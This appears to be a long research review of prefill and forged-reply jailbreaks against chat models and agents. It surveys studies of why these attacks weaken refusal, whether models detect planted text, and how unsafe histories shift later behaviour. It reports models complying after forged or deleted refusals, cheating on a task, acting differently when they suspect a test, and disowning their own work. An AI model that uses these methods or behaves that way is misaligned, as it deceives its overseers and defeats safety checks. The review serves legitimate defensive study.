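If shallowness causes the weakness, models whose training reaches further into the reply should resist prefills better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports this pattern in three models. Compared with standard preference training, a staged training method made the models more resistant to prefills and suppressed unsafe answers about three times as strongly in total, including well past the opening. But it also suppressed them more strongly at the first tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

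Shallow alignment also doesn't fully explain the effect of text inside the current reply. Lyu and colleagues let the chat models Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B begin with a genuine-looking refusal, then inserted a short harmful passage partway through. The models followed the passage and gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time. They abandoned the refusal even though it occupied the first tokens, where it should matter if alignment is shallow. Their continuations depended more on the latest text than on how the reply had started.

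### A new turn brings back the chance to refuse

Shallow alignment explains less well why forged earlier replies work, because the model still writes its new reply from the first token, where safety training has its strongest effect.

In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues show that inserting the marker that opens an assistant turn after a long harmful prefill can make a model refuse to continue. With a 100-token prefill and no extra marker, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time. With the marker, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens of harmful text. The effect was weaker on models with less safety training, such as a distilled DeepSeek model.

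They also found that a simple classifier using an open-weight model's internal state at the inserted marker could distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones with over 99.5% accuracy. In Llama 3.1 8B, as the reply got longer, the two kinds became easier to distinguish at the marker but harder at the last ordinary token. The model seems to accumulate evidence of harm as it processes the reply, and the marker seems to cause it to use that evidence.

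Such a marker always follows a forged earlier reply. If shallow alignment were the only problem, forged replies should have little effect, and openly harmful ones might even make refusal more likely by giving the model more evidence of harm. Some results fit this prediction. In Miao and colleagues' tests, forged answers to bluntly worded requests worked less well than milder ones. In another study, histories full of harmful answers without reasoning made models safer than no history at all.

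But many forged replies work, so they must be changing something else. Even when safety training is at full strength at the first token, the model may not refuse if the forged reply has changed how it interprets the request. In the Context Compliance Attack, the user's last message may be just "yes". Zhang and colleagues instead tested a case where the original request was openly harmful and no new user message followed the harmful text.

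### Continuation and priming

Miao and colleagues call this effect contextual priming, after the finding in psychology that exposure to one thing can influence how people respond to the next. The name doesn't explain what happens inside the model, but studies of ordinary tasks suggest that models rely heavily on their earlier replies.

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied agents working through mazes, web shopping and other multi-step tasks. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens to compute the next one. As the conversation got longer, a growing share of the models' attention went to their own earlier replies, while the share going to user messages stayed about the same. Each token also attended unusually strongly to tokens at about the same place in earlier replies, as one would expect if the model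 were copying their layout.

Periodically clearing most of the history raised the average score over eight tasks from 54.4 to 68.9 on Qwen3 8B, and from 64.6 to 71.1 on GPT-4o mini. Clearing also shortens the input and removes old user messages, so less copying may not account for the whole gain. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) similarly reports that models given new information usually stuck closely to their previous answer, even if it was wrong.

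The replies in these studies were genuine and the tasks harmless. The Microsoft study of Crescendo comes closer to forged-reply jailbreaks. The researchers kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how much of the conversation preceded it. When only the last user message came before the answer, the classifier usually labeled a large share of the answer's tokens as harmful. Adding one earlier exchange usually cut that share sharply, and longer histories tended to cut it further. With the full conversation included, Llama 3 8B's representation of the answer was closer to its representations of harmless text than to those of harmful text.

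This could explain how an attack succeeds even when the model has a new chance to refuse. The model still refuses what it recognizes as harmful, but the history has made the answer look like a natural part of a harmless discussion. The explanation is consistent with the finding that attacks worked better with mild forged replies. It also doesn't require the model to treat the forged replies as its own, which is consistent with the results barely changing when the researchers removed the assistant labels.

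### Where a prefill takes hold

A prefill comes after the request, so it can't change how the model has already processed the request. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, independent researcher Alex Kwon investigated what the prefill changes instead. He mainly tested four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and checked some results at 7 and 14 billion.

Prefilling the reply of Qwen2.5 1.5B with a short agreeable opening cut its refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A classifier reading the model's state at the end of the request gave an average harm score of 0.975 to the requests that the model now answered and 0.055 to harmless ones. The model computes that state before it reaches the prefill, so the prefill could not have altered these scores. They show that the model internally represented the requests as harmful but still complied.

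Kwon then tried to restore refusals by adding the internal signal for harm to the model's activity while it processed the reply. He split the span covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens in half.

| Where Kwon added the harm signal | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Whole stretch | 41% |
| First half | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| First position only | 9% |

The "first half" in the paper's title is only the prefill and about seven generated tokens. Adding the signal only to the generated tokens had almost no effect. Random signals of the same strength also restored some refusals, 14% on average in a related test, so not all of the recovery was specific to harm. Kwon got better results with a fuller intervention, which measured how the model's state differed between ordinary refusals and prefilled replies, then added the difference to prefilled replies for new requests. Refusals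 rose to 74%, compared with none for a random signal.

These experiments locate the effect, but they don't show whether the prefill suppresses a safety mechanism or gives the model text to continue. To find out, Kwon stopped the first generated tokens from attending to the prefill. The refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Removing the same amount of attention from other parts of the input made almost no difference, and neither did blocking attention to the prefill later in the reply.

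He then repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, which has had no safety training and so has no refusal mechanism to suppress. Cutting attention to the prefill lowered harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control stayed at 64%. On a 7-billion-parameter base model, harmful content fell from 68% to 30%, with the control at 66%. The chat and base models depended on the prefill similarly, which suggests that most of its effect comes from the model's ordinary tendency to continue text.

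Kwon also began the reply to a harmful request by agreeing to write a poem instead, and the model produced no harmful content. To weaken refusal, the opening had to lead toward the harmful answer, not just sound agreeable.

Safety training left the chat model with some tendency to refuse, but it was too weak to overcome the prefill. When the prefill's influence weakened, the chat model shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability to refusal words as the base model did.

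This is the most detailed evidence for continuation, but it comes from small models. Cutting attention restored refusal in only about a quarter of cases, so the prefill must also act through other routes. On the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the prefill alone was weaker, leaving 24% of requests refused, and cutting attention did not clearly raise that rate. Kwon tested only prefills, and a forged earlier reply could work differently.

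The finding doesn't rule out asymmetric training either. Safety training can't have created a dependence that base models already have, but a lack of suitable examples could explain why training didn't remove it.

### The same text on either side of the marker

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared positions on a much larger scale. The study tested 32 open-weight models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, using five sets of requests, two of which already included other jailbreak techniques. For each request, another model wrote a short passage that sounded like the start of cooperative reasoning. The researchers put the passage either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the assistant's reply. The two inputs differed only in whether the passage came before or after the markers that end the user's turn and open the assistant's.

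| Mode | Increase with passage at end of user message | Increase with passage at start of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 5.0 points | 41.4 points |
| Reasoning first | 2.8 points | 34.6 points |

The increases are in percentage points, compared with sending the request without the passage. The gap is large and appears across many model families, so the passage's position clearly matters. Some of the gap in the reasoning mode comes from the scoring, which counted a reply as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was unsafe. On one set of requests, moving a stronger version of the passage into the reply raised the average share of unsafe reasoning across nine models from 6.7% to 26.0%, but raised the share of unsafe final answers only from 8.5% to 16.6%. The judge model also sometimes flagged reasoning that discussed harm before refusing.

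Li, Zhen and colleagues attribute the gap to asymmetric training and recency, the tendency of models to attend most to the latest tokens. Their short proof that a passage does more harm in the reply than in the user's message assumes that the last few tokens receive nearly all the attention. Those tokens are the harmful passage when it is in the reply, but the harmless markers when it is in the user's message, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption.

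Their experiment can't separate the explanations, because moving the passage changes three things at once. The passage gets the assistant label, becomes the opening of the reply, and ends up right next to the tokens the model generates. Asymmetric training, shallow alignment and continuation each predict a large increase from this move.

The researchers also tried the attack on commercial models. On one set of requests, the success rate rose from under 2% to between 76% and 84% on two Gemini 3 models, but only from 1.9% to 3.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepts prefills. Chat models therefore don't inevitably trust text under the assistant label, though the result doesn't show whether training or a separate filter protected Claude. The rate on GPT-5.2 stayed at 0.2%, but OpenAI's interface may have treated the passage as a finished earlier reply, which would make that a test of a different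 attack.

### Which explanation fits which attack

Shallow alignment and continuation are complementary explanations for why prefills weaken refusal. The prefill occupies the position where the model would normally refuse, and the model then continues the reply from there. Asymmetric training may explain why models don't learn to stop partway.

Priming better explains why forged earlier replies work, because the model can still refuse in its next reply and the content of the forged reply makes a large difference. It is still unclear whether the assistant label adds much, because studies that moved the text into a user message had conflicting results. Imitated turns carry the user label, so asymmetric training can explain their effect only if the model treats the text as its own. Otherwise priming is the simpler explanation, including for long transcripts full of examples to copy.

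An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by putting the same passage in three places: at the start of the current reply, in a finished earlier reply, and in a user message that credits it to someone else. The passage in the user message would need rewording so that it didn't sound like the model. In the second and third versions, the same neutral user message would follow the passage, so that the passage was equally far from the new reply in both. A fourth version without the passage would be the baseline.

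If shallow alignment is the main cause, only the first version should do much better than the baseline. If priming is the main cause, the second and third should also work, about equally well, and both should work less well if the passage is on another topic. A large advantage for the second over the third would mean that text influences a model more when the model treats it as its own. To test whether training caused this, researchers could train two copies of a base model on the same safety data and give one copy additional examples in which refusals follow unsafe earlier replies. If asymmetric training is the cause, the advantage should shrink in that copy.

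## Whether models notice that a reply is not their own

If planted text works because a model treats it as its own, a model that could detect the forgery might be harder to jailbreak. Planting something harmful and seeing whether the model objects is not a reliable test of this ability, because a model that declines to continue a plan for taking over the world may refuse to write such plans no matter who started them.

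Wang and colleagues therefore used harmless preferences, such as favoring blockbuster games over indie games, which a model has no reason to reject because of its safety training. They also left out political questions, since a model might disown an opinion only because it clashes with the character its developer gave it.

They measured prefill detection and prefill resistance separately. Detection means that a model, when asked, correctly reports that earlier text was not its own. Resistance means that it returns to its usual behavior despite the text, whether or not it reports that the text is foreign. Both terms cover forged earlier replies as well as prefills.

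### How the test works

GPT-5 wrote the questions, such as whether to spend a weekend in the countryside or in a city. The final set had 1,527 questions, each worded in seven ways. The researchers kept a question for a model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 652 questions. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test.

For each question, the researchers planted text in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer, or in a finished earlier reply. Some texts argued for the option the model usually rejects, and others for the one it usually picks. In the main test, the model had written these texts itself in response to a separate request that told it which side to take, so they may have matched its style even though they came from outside the conversation. The researchers couldn't plant text in closed models' real reasoning, so they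 put it in the visible answer, in a block labeled as thinking.

GPT-5 then judged whether the model's final choice differed from the planted one, and a different choice counted as resistance. To measure detection, the researchers asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. The model had to pick one of two fixed answers without reasoning first.

### What Claude Opus 4.5 detected and resisted

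When the planted reasoning argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 detected the tampering in about 35% of cases. It never flagged genuine text. Wang and colleagues combine the two results in a measure called balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of planted text flagged + share of genuine text accepted)

For Opus this gives (35% + 100%) / 2 = 67.5%. A model that always claimed to be the author, or always denied it, would get 50%. Although Opus scored above that, it still missed about two-thirds of the tampered cases.

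| Where the planted text was | Detected | Resisted without detecting | Detected but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 28% | 4% |

With a forged earlier reply, Opus both detected the forgery and resisted it in 5% of cases, and did neither in 63%. It usually went along with the forgery, and when it returned to its own preference, it rarely identified the forged reply as not its own.

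When the opening of its reply was planted, the model more often detected the text but complied anyway, possibly because it had no new turn in which to start again. The request for one final answer after a forged reply may also have prompted it to reconsider.

The detection question came after Opus's answer, so in the "detected but complied" cases, Opus may have complied without noticing the forgery and recognized it only when asked.

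Opus's balanced accuracy on planted reasoning rose to 96% when it could reason before answering. On forged earlier replies, it rose from near chance to about 70% when Opus could reason first or when the question explained in detail how such attacks work. Accuracy fell when the question didn't mention prefill attacks. The rates in the table are therefore closer to a minimum than to the most Opus can detect.

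Detection varied widely among the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of the planted reasoning and 66% of the planted openings, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost none of either. Across all eight models, detection and resistance were barely correlated (r = 0.08).

### Style and preference

To see what detection and resistance depend on, the researchers had other models rewrite the planted text in their own style while keeping the argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. For a model that detected 20% of the original texts, a factor of 4.7 would raise the rate to about 54%. Planted text that argued against the model's preference multiplied the odds by only 1.7 to 1.8 for these three models. Gemini 3 Flash's detection depended on whether the text argued against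 its preference, and not on the style.

Across the eight models, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times higher when the text opposed the model's preference, while a change of style had no consistent effect. A model with no idea who wrote the text would probably show the same pattern, because resisting text that matched its preference would mean abandoning that preference.

The importance of style fits the role-probe experiments described earlier, in which text that sounded like the model registered internally as the model's own. It also means that better imitation can evade detection. When the model writing the planted text first saw five of the target's ordinary answers, Opus's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning and to zero for the other two positions. Opus flagged 93% of texts rewritten in pirate dialect, while DeepSeek V3 flagged none.

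A second set of 331 questions, about ethics and traits such as power-seeking, shows why the harmless set was needed. With planted reasoning, Opus resisted 87% of the time on these questions, compared with 49% on the harmless set, but its balanced accuracy at detecting planted text fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. A study that measured only resistance could have wrongly concluded that Opus was much better at recognizing forgeries on serious subjects. When Opus did object, it criticized the question or described the planted text as its own mistake, but it almost never said that the text was not its own.

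### Disowning longer transcripts

Wang and colleagues also gave models synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying model parameters out of a company's systems. When asked about the earlier messages, Opus 4.5 said 88% of the time that it had not written them.

The researchers couldn't measure a false-alarm rate for that figure because they had no transcripts in which Opus itself had behaved so badly. A model that disowned all misconduct, including its own, would score 100%. This is a realistic concern because in one test on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work.

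The researchers could make a proper comparison with harmless transcripts because they could collect genuine ones from each model. The results depended heavily on the kind of transcript. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on programming sessions but 52% on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% on programming sessions and 74% on ordinary chats.

Some of these answers relied on cues that have little to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify a programming session as their own if it had succeeded. When shown a successful session by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini identified it as its own and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

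Formatting was another cue. The testing software had attached tags to some of GPT-5.2's messages. The tested models could see these tags, but people reading the transcripts in the software's viewer could not. Opus 4.5 cited the tags as evidence that it had not written the messages. Removing them cut its attribution rate on chats from 34% to 10% but raised it on programming sessions.

### Why models rarely object unprompted

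In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, sometimes with one assistant reply replaced, and asked how likely it was that someone had tampered with that reply. Opus 4.6 would rate a random replaced reply as more suspicious than a random original about 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4.1 Mini scored 34%. The original replies came from public datasets, not from the tested models, so the experiment tests whether a model can spot a reply that doesn't fit with the rest, not whether it recognizes its own writing.

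When the researchers only asked the models to continue, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the planted reply was an unrelated passage about a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the probability of tampering at 100% when asked, but continued the conversation without mentioning the passage. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues from the same project, also described models' ability to notice tampering as inconsistent, shallow and rarely spontaneous.

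A possible reason comes from Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, who found that models react to their own text in one way and report on it in another. They measured the reaction using entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next token:

H = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over every possible next token v. H is 0.69 if a model is split 50–50 between two tokens, and 0.06 if it is 99% sure of one of them. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five chat models read answers that they and the others had written. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading the other models'. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and strongest in those with about 70 billion. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B didn't show it, so the effect seems to come from the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

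To study explicit reports, the researchers told the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B to answer a question and then say whether someone had prefilled the answer. For example, they might ask it to think of a food, then prefill its answer with a few words about haggis. The model seems to settle on a topic while reading the question and later compare this choice with the answer. When the researchers replaced its stored representation of the question with one from a question specifically about haggis, it stopped reporting a prefill.

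The swap worked even after the answer was complete, just before the model began to assess it, so the comparison seems to happen only when the model has to report on its answer. If other models work the same way, this could explain why so few object without being asked. But the evidence comes from eight pairs of simple questions and one fairly old model.

Comparing an answer with a stored intention looks like introspection, but that claim needs some caution. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of experiments on a related ability, in which researchers insert concepts into a model's internal activity and test whether the model notices them. He found the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other factors could account for much of the apparent introspection.

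### Harmful prefills and altered reasoning

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) tested whether ten open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families recognize harmful answers that began with a prefill. After each answer, they asked the model, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?", a question taken from Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. When the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models still said they had meant the answer 25.3% of the time on average.

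The models may not have recognized the forgery in the other three-quarters of cases. Without a prefill, they had usually refused, so the comparison is between claiming a refusal and claiming a harmful answer, which a model could tell apart by content alone. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues edited six models to suppress refusal. The edited models claimed prefilled answers about as often as ordinary ones, although random edits of the same kind also had some effect on several models.

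Harmless prefills on unrelated subjects gave mixed results. Two Qwen models that often disowned harmful prefills treated the harmless ones like their ordinary answers, so they seem to have noticed the harm. Two Gemma models distinguished harmless prefills from their own answers at least as well as they did harmful ones, so refusal can't be the whole explanation. The results again depended on the question asked. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, three Qwen models almost always said no, with or without a prefill.

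Nguyen and colleagues also trained models to answer the question about intention correctly. Every model with at least 8 billion parameters improved, but most of the trained models also became more likely to comply with a harmful prefill. The researchers suggest that training models to answer the later question also changed how they continue planted text, because both use the same parameters.

Altered reasoning is even harder for models to spot. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a large Qwen3 reasoning model. They altered the reasoning in half of the cases and warned the models that they might have. The models usually did only slightly better than chance, and often not by a statistically significant margin. On two of the three question sets, this was mostly true even when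 the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. In early experiments without the warning, accuracy was at chance.

The models were also no better at noticing changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. When they did notice a change, they seem to have noticed that something was odd, not that someone else had written it. When told that the researchers had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but they could almost never find a step the researchers had paraphrased or deleted.

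This seems at odds with Opus 4.5's better results on planted reasoning, but the method may explain part of the difference. When Opus explained why it had flagged planted reasoning, it cited an unusual structure 97% of the time, mostly the visible thinking block that stood in for its real reasoning. A model's explanation isn't always the real cause of its answer, but these explanations suggest that Opus may be worse at detecting edits to its genuine reasoning.

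Napa and colleagues suspect that the leading closed models would do better than the four they tested, but those models' interfaces don't accept planted reasoning. All these detection studies date from the first half of 2026, so they don't cover the newest commercial models either. Outside researchers could repeat only the forged-reply part of Wang and colleagues' test on Anthropic's newer models, because those models don't accept prefills.

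### Safety tests that use fabricated histories

Researchers often fabricate a history to see what a model does after it has apparently misbehaved, because such situations rarely arise naturally. If the model recognizes the history as foreign, a good result may not predict what it would do after its own misconduct. Wang and colleagues recommend measuring detection and resistance separately and checking the raw requests for hidden formatting. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead starts from real conversations, then uses a judge model to check whether the continued transcript looks less realistic than the original. It also scans for signs that the model suspects a test, which can change behavior a great deal. In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a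 task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line that described the task as part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

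## How safety behavior holds up when the history contains unsafe replies

It is still unclear how much a forged reply's effect depends on it appearing to be the model's own. To find out, researchers would have to change only the apparent author, keeping the text and the final request the same.

### Changing only the author

In the mystery-novel example, the text could be a paragraph that gives away the ending of one novel, and the final request could ask for the ending of another. In one version the paragraph is the assistant's reply, and in the other the user pastes it in. As in the three-position experiment proposed earlier, the paragraph should be equally far from the final request in both versions and shouldn't sound like the model.

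Moving a paragraph changes the shape of the conversation, which might affect refusal even if the paragraph were harmless. Two more versions, with a harmless paragraph in each position, would account for this. If C(author, text) is the share of final requests that the model complies with, the effect of authorship is

[C(assistant, unsafe) − C(assistant, harmless)] − [C(user, unsafe) − C(user, harmless)].

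In a made-up example, a model complies 5% of the time after a harmless paragraph in either the user's or the assistant's turn, 30% after an unsafe paragraph in the user's turn, and 50% after the same unsafe paragraph in the assistant's turn. The unsafe paragraph adds 25 percentage points in the user's turn and 45 in the assistant's, so moving it from the user's turn to the assistant's adds 20 points.

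No one appears to have published this experiment with refusal as the outcome. The three closest studies, described earlier, moved forged replies into a user message and found differences of about 4 to 61 points. But they merged several turns into one message, so they changed the number of turns as well as the author.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) changes the author more cleanly but measures ratings, not refusals. Models rated their own earlier outputs more favorably than identical outputs that the researchers attributed to other models. In one setting, the models rated how harmful short stories were. A model might be similarly lenient toward a forged reply that it takes for its own. But a lenient rating doesn't show that the model would comply with a request, and the tests attributed the other outputs to AI models, not to users.

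### Editing the history but not the final request

In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the final request fixed and changed the conversation before it. They started from conversations in which a role-play attack had used a series of scenes to lead a model toward a harmful answer. They then shuffled the scenes, cut each one to its first 30% or 50%, kept only the last one or two, or inserted a refusal.

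All of these changes made the model less likely to comply. The final request was the same every time, so the history must have affected the answer, but it is harder to say which feature was responsible. The researchers conclude from the shuffling that the conversation's order matters as well as its content. However, a shuffled story also makes less sense, and the final request may refer to something that no longer comes right before it. Keeping only the last two scenes lowered compliance more than keeping only the last one, perhaps because the earlier scene was confusing without its setup.

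The inserted refusals are more relevant to forged replies because they leave the other scenes intact. A refusal lowered compliance wherever it appeared, most strongly when it came late in the conversation or replaced the first scene. Zhou and colleagues also found that forged refusals made models refuse more often. Someone who can edit a history may therefore increase compliance by deleting refusals, as in Crescendo, without adding any harmful text.

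The experiment can't show whether the assistant label matters. The method puts the role description, the history and the current request in one prompt with its own speaker markers, so the earlier replies may have reached the model as part of a user message.

The history also explains less of the attack's success than these tests might suggest. On Llama 3 8B, the full method succeeded on 94% of the requests in JailbreakBench, and on about 70% when the researchers removed the accumulated history. An internal signal associated with refusal fell from 2.35 for the plain request to 0.13 after the first turn and to about zero by the third, so most of the drop came before many compliant replies had built up. The first turn already contained a reworded request and an invented professional role, which probably caused most of the effect.

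### Changing one fact

In *DailySafe*, Deng, Rong and colleagues (2026) edited something the user had said and left the assistant's replies unchanged, the reverse of what a test of forged replies would do. Their benchmark has 195 everyday conversations with photos, in which a risk builds up although the user wants nothing harmful. In one, the user has cut raw chicken on a board and later wants to cut tomatoes on the same board.

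For 60 of the conversations, the researchers wrote two versions that differed in a single earlier user message. In one pair, a garage has 2.10 meters of clearance, and the user says the vehicle is 2.26 meters tall in one version and 2.00 meters tall in the other. The table shows how often four current models supported the user's plan.

| Model | Risk present | Risk cleared | Interventions that became support once the risk was cleared |
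|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.2% | 84.4% | 82.8% |

Changing one fact usually changed the advice, even though the assistant's earlier replies stayed the same. In half of the pairs, those replies were only neutral acknowledgments, and support for the plan still rose by 57 to 66 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 classified all the answers, including its own, but the differences are too large for a slightly biased judge to explain. Earlier user messages therefore affect the models' safety judgments.

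The same method would work for forged replies. Researchers could leave the vehicle at 2.26 meters and edit the assistant's earlier reply to say that the vehicle will fit. If the model then advised driving in, it would have followed the forged reply over a fact stated in the conversation. In another version, the user could pass on the same assurance from a friend. Comparing the two would test whether it matters who gave the assurance, without using any harmful material.

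In the main benchmark, the models continued from their own replies, some of which were unsafe. One user planned to sleep in a breathing mask with magnetic clips next to a partner with a pacemaker. Gemini 3.8 Flash first allowed this if they kept some distance, then told the user in its next reply to switch to an older mask. Another user was fitting a bed rail that was unsafe with their thin replacement mattress. Claude Sonnet 5 suggested an improvised fix and later approved the finished setup. A model may therefore correct an unsafe reply or build on it, but two cases are too few to tell which is more common.

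Deng and colleagues also put all the user's messages and images into one request, so that the model had no earlier replies to continue from. The average share of safe conversations across 16 models hardly changed, from 57.4% to 56.2%. It rose for seven models and fell for nine, with changes from -10.8 to +6.5 points. If the models' own replies generally led them to give unsafe advice, removing those replies should have raised the average. The comparison is rough, however, because a model that answers only once has fewer chances both to make a mistake and to step in.

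### Long conversations in which unsafe replies build up

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) let unsafe replies accumulate naturally. They tested three open-weight models on two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the tested model played a user who kept pursuing the request.

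In the shorter experiment, the model wrote two replies to each message and the simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, so the conversation had branched into 2,048 paths by the model's sixth reply. The researchers repeated this ten times for each model and request. The longer experiment used 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request, up to the model's 51st reply. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

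| Model and request | Safe at first reply | Safe at sixth reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Each first-reply figure in the branching experiment comes from only 20 replies, two from each of the ten trees. But these small samples can't explain the decline, which is large and appears for every model and both requests.

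The models wrote all these replies themselves, and as the conversations got longer, the user also kept asking, added context and tried new wording. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that they can't separate these influences from the effect of the earlier replies. They did find that the simulated user's messages generally became safer over time while the model's replies became less safe, which suggests that the latest message alone doesn't determine the answer. However, a message that looks harmless to a classifier can still help the user pursue the harmful goal, like the "Yes, please" in the mystery-novel example. The classifier may also have rated later replies as less safe because of the conversation around them.

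The branching design would allow a closer test of how much difference a single unsafe reply makes. When one of the model's two replies to the same message is safe and the other is unsafe, everything before them is identical, so researchers could send the same follow-up after each and compare the next replies. Salmani and Lewis don't report such a comparison.

Longer conversations don't always make models less safe. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models told to play a character were at first more likely than ordinary models to follow harmful requests. As the conversations went on, they refused such requests more often and behaved more like the ordinary models. The content of a conversation therefore seems to matter more than its length.

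### Agents that take over a harmful record

An agent often has to choose its next step after a long log of earlier actions, which another model may have taken. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, tested whether harmful actions in the log lead the model to choose more of them. The test used 100 short scenarios from ten fields, including healthcare, finance and content moderation. In each scenario, the log shows three harmful actions, and the model picks the next action from four options, two of which are unsafe. A model choosing at random would pick an unsafe option half the time.

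| Earlier actions | Instruction to stay consistent with the history | Unsafe choices by the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | No | Under 4% |
| Harmful | Yes | 91–98% |
| Safe | Yes | Under 7% |

The harmful history and the instruction each had little effect alone. Models given both made unsafe choices nearly every time, and often went further than the earlier actions required, for example by inventing intentions to explain those actions.

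The first row is reassuring because the strongest models don't seem to continue a harmful record merely because it is there. The second row is more worrying, because anyone who can forge a history through a developer interface can usually write the system instructions too, and asking an agent to be consistent is a normal developer request. The follow-up message in a forged-reply jailbreak may have a similar effect, since it asks the model to continue something it appears to have started.

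The test is limited evidence about forged replies because choosing from four written options, though easier to control than real agent work, is less realistic. The harmful actions could also have come from another model, so the results don't show whether a model's behavior depends on treating those actions as its own.

Forged records can also mislead an agent about facts. If a forged log shows that the user agreed to delete some files or that a safety check passed, an agent that goes ahead may be acting sensibly on false information. Training it to refuse harmful requests wouldn't solve this, because the request would be harmless if the record were true. The agent would have to confirm the claim with the user or with a source that the attacker can't edit.

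### Anthropic's tests of its own models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes prefills as "sometimes effective" at producing harmful behavior. In its example, the assistant has just refused a request, and the prefill makes it appear to change its mind. An internal test of prefills found that an early version of Opus 4 was seriously vulnerable. Anthropic then made the model more resistant, until it was only slightly more vulnerable than earlier models. The card gives no success rates for prefills.

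In one test of many-shot jailbreaking, Claude Opus 4 acted on requests for harmful advice about 25% of the time after a long invented dialogue, almost exactly as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 3. Anthropic called these weaknesses concerning but argued that they didn't undermine its protections against the most serious misuse, which include safeguards outside the model.

A year later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 included a measure specifically for forged replies, called "full-turn prefill susceptibility". An investigator model ran about 2,900 test sessions with each Claude model, based on about 1,450 scenarios. It could write the user's messages, simulate tools and insert harmful turns written as if by the tested model. Another model then scored how concerning the tested model's behavior was. Sonnet 5 did slightly worse than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6,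 although Anthropic says such behavior remained rare.

Sonnet 5 had improved against most other kinds of misuse. In a contest where experts hid malicious instructions in material the models would read, 0.19% of attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 1.41% against Sonnet 4.6. Evidently, a model can become more resistant to hostile text from outside sources without becoming more resistant to text presented as its own replies.

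The score for forged replies is an average of ratings of how concerning the behavior was, not an attack success rate. It covers only the sessions where the investigator chose to plant text. The investigator also adapts to the model's answers, so two models don't face identical histories. The score therefore can't separate the effect of the planted replies from the effect of the surrounding scenario.

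In about 6% of all sessions, mostly in the most extreme scenarios, Sonnet 5's reasoning also included suspicions that it was being tested. In one scenario, where the planted text involved a rogue AI, the reasoning described the situation as probably an evaluation of whether the model would continue to comply. Good behavior after an obviously staged history may not carry over to a forged history that looks real.

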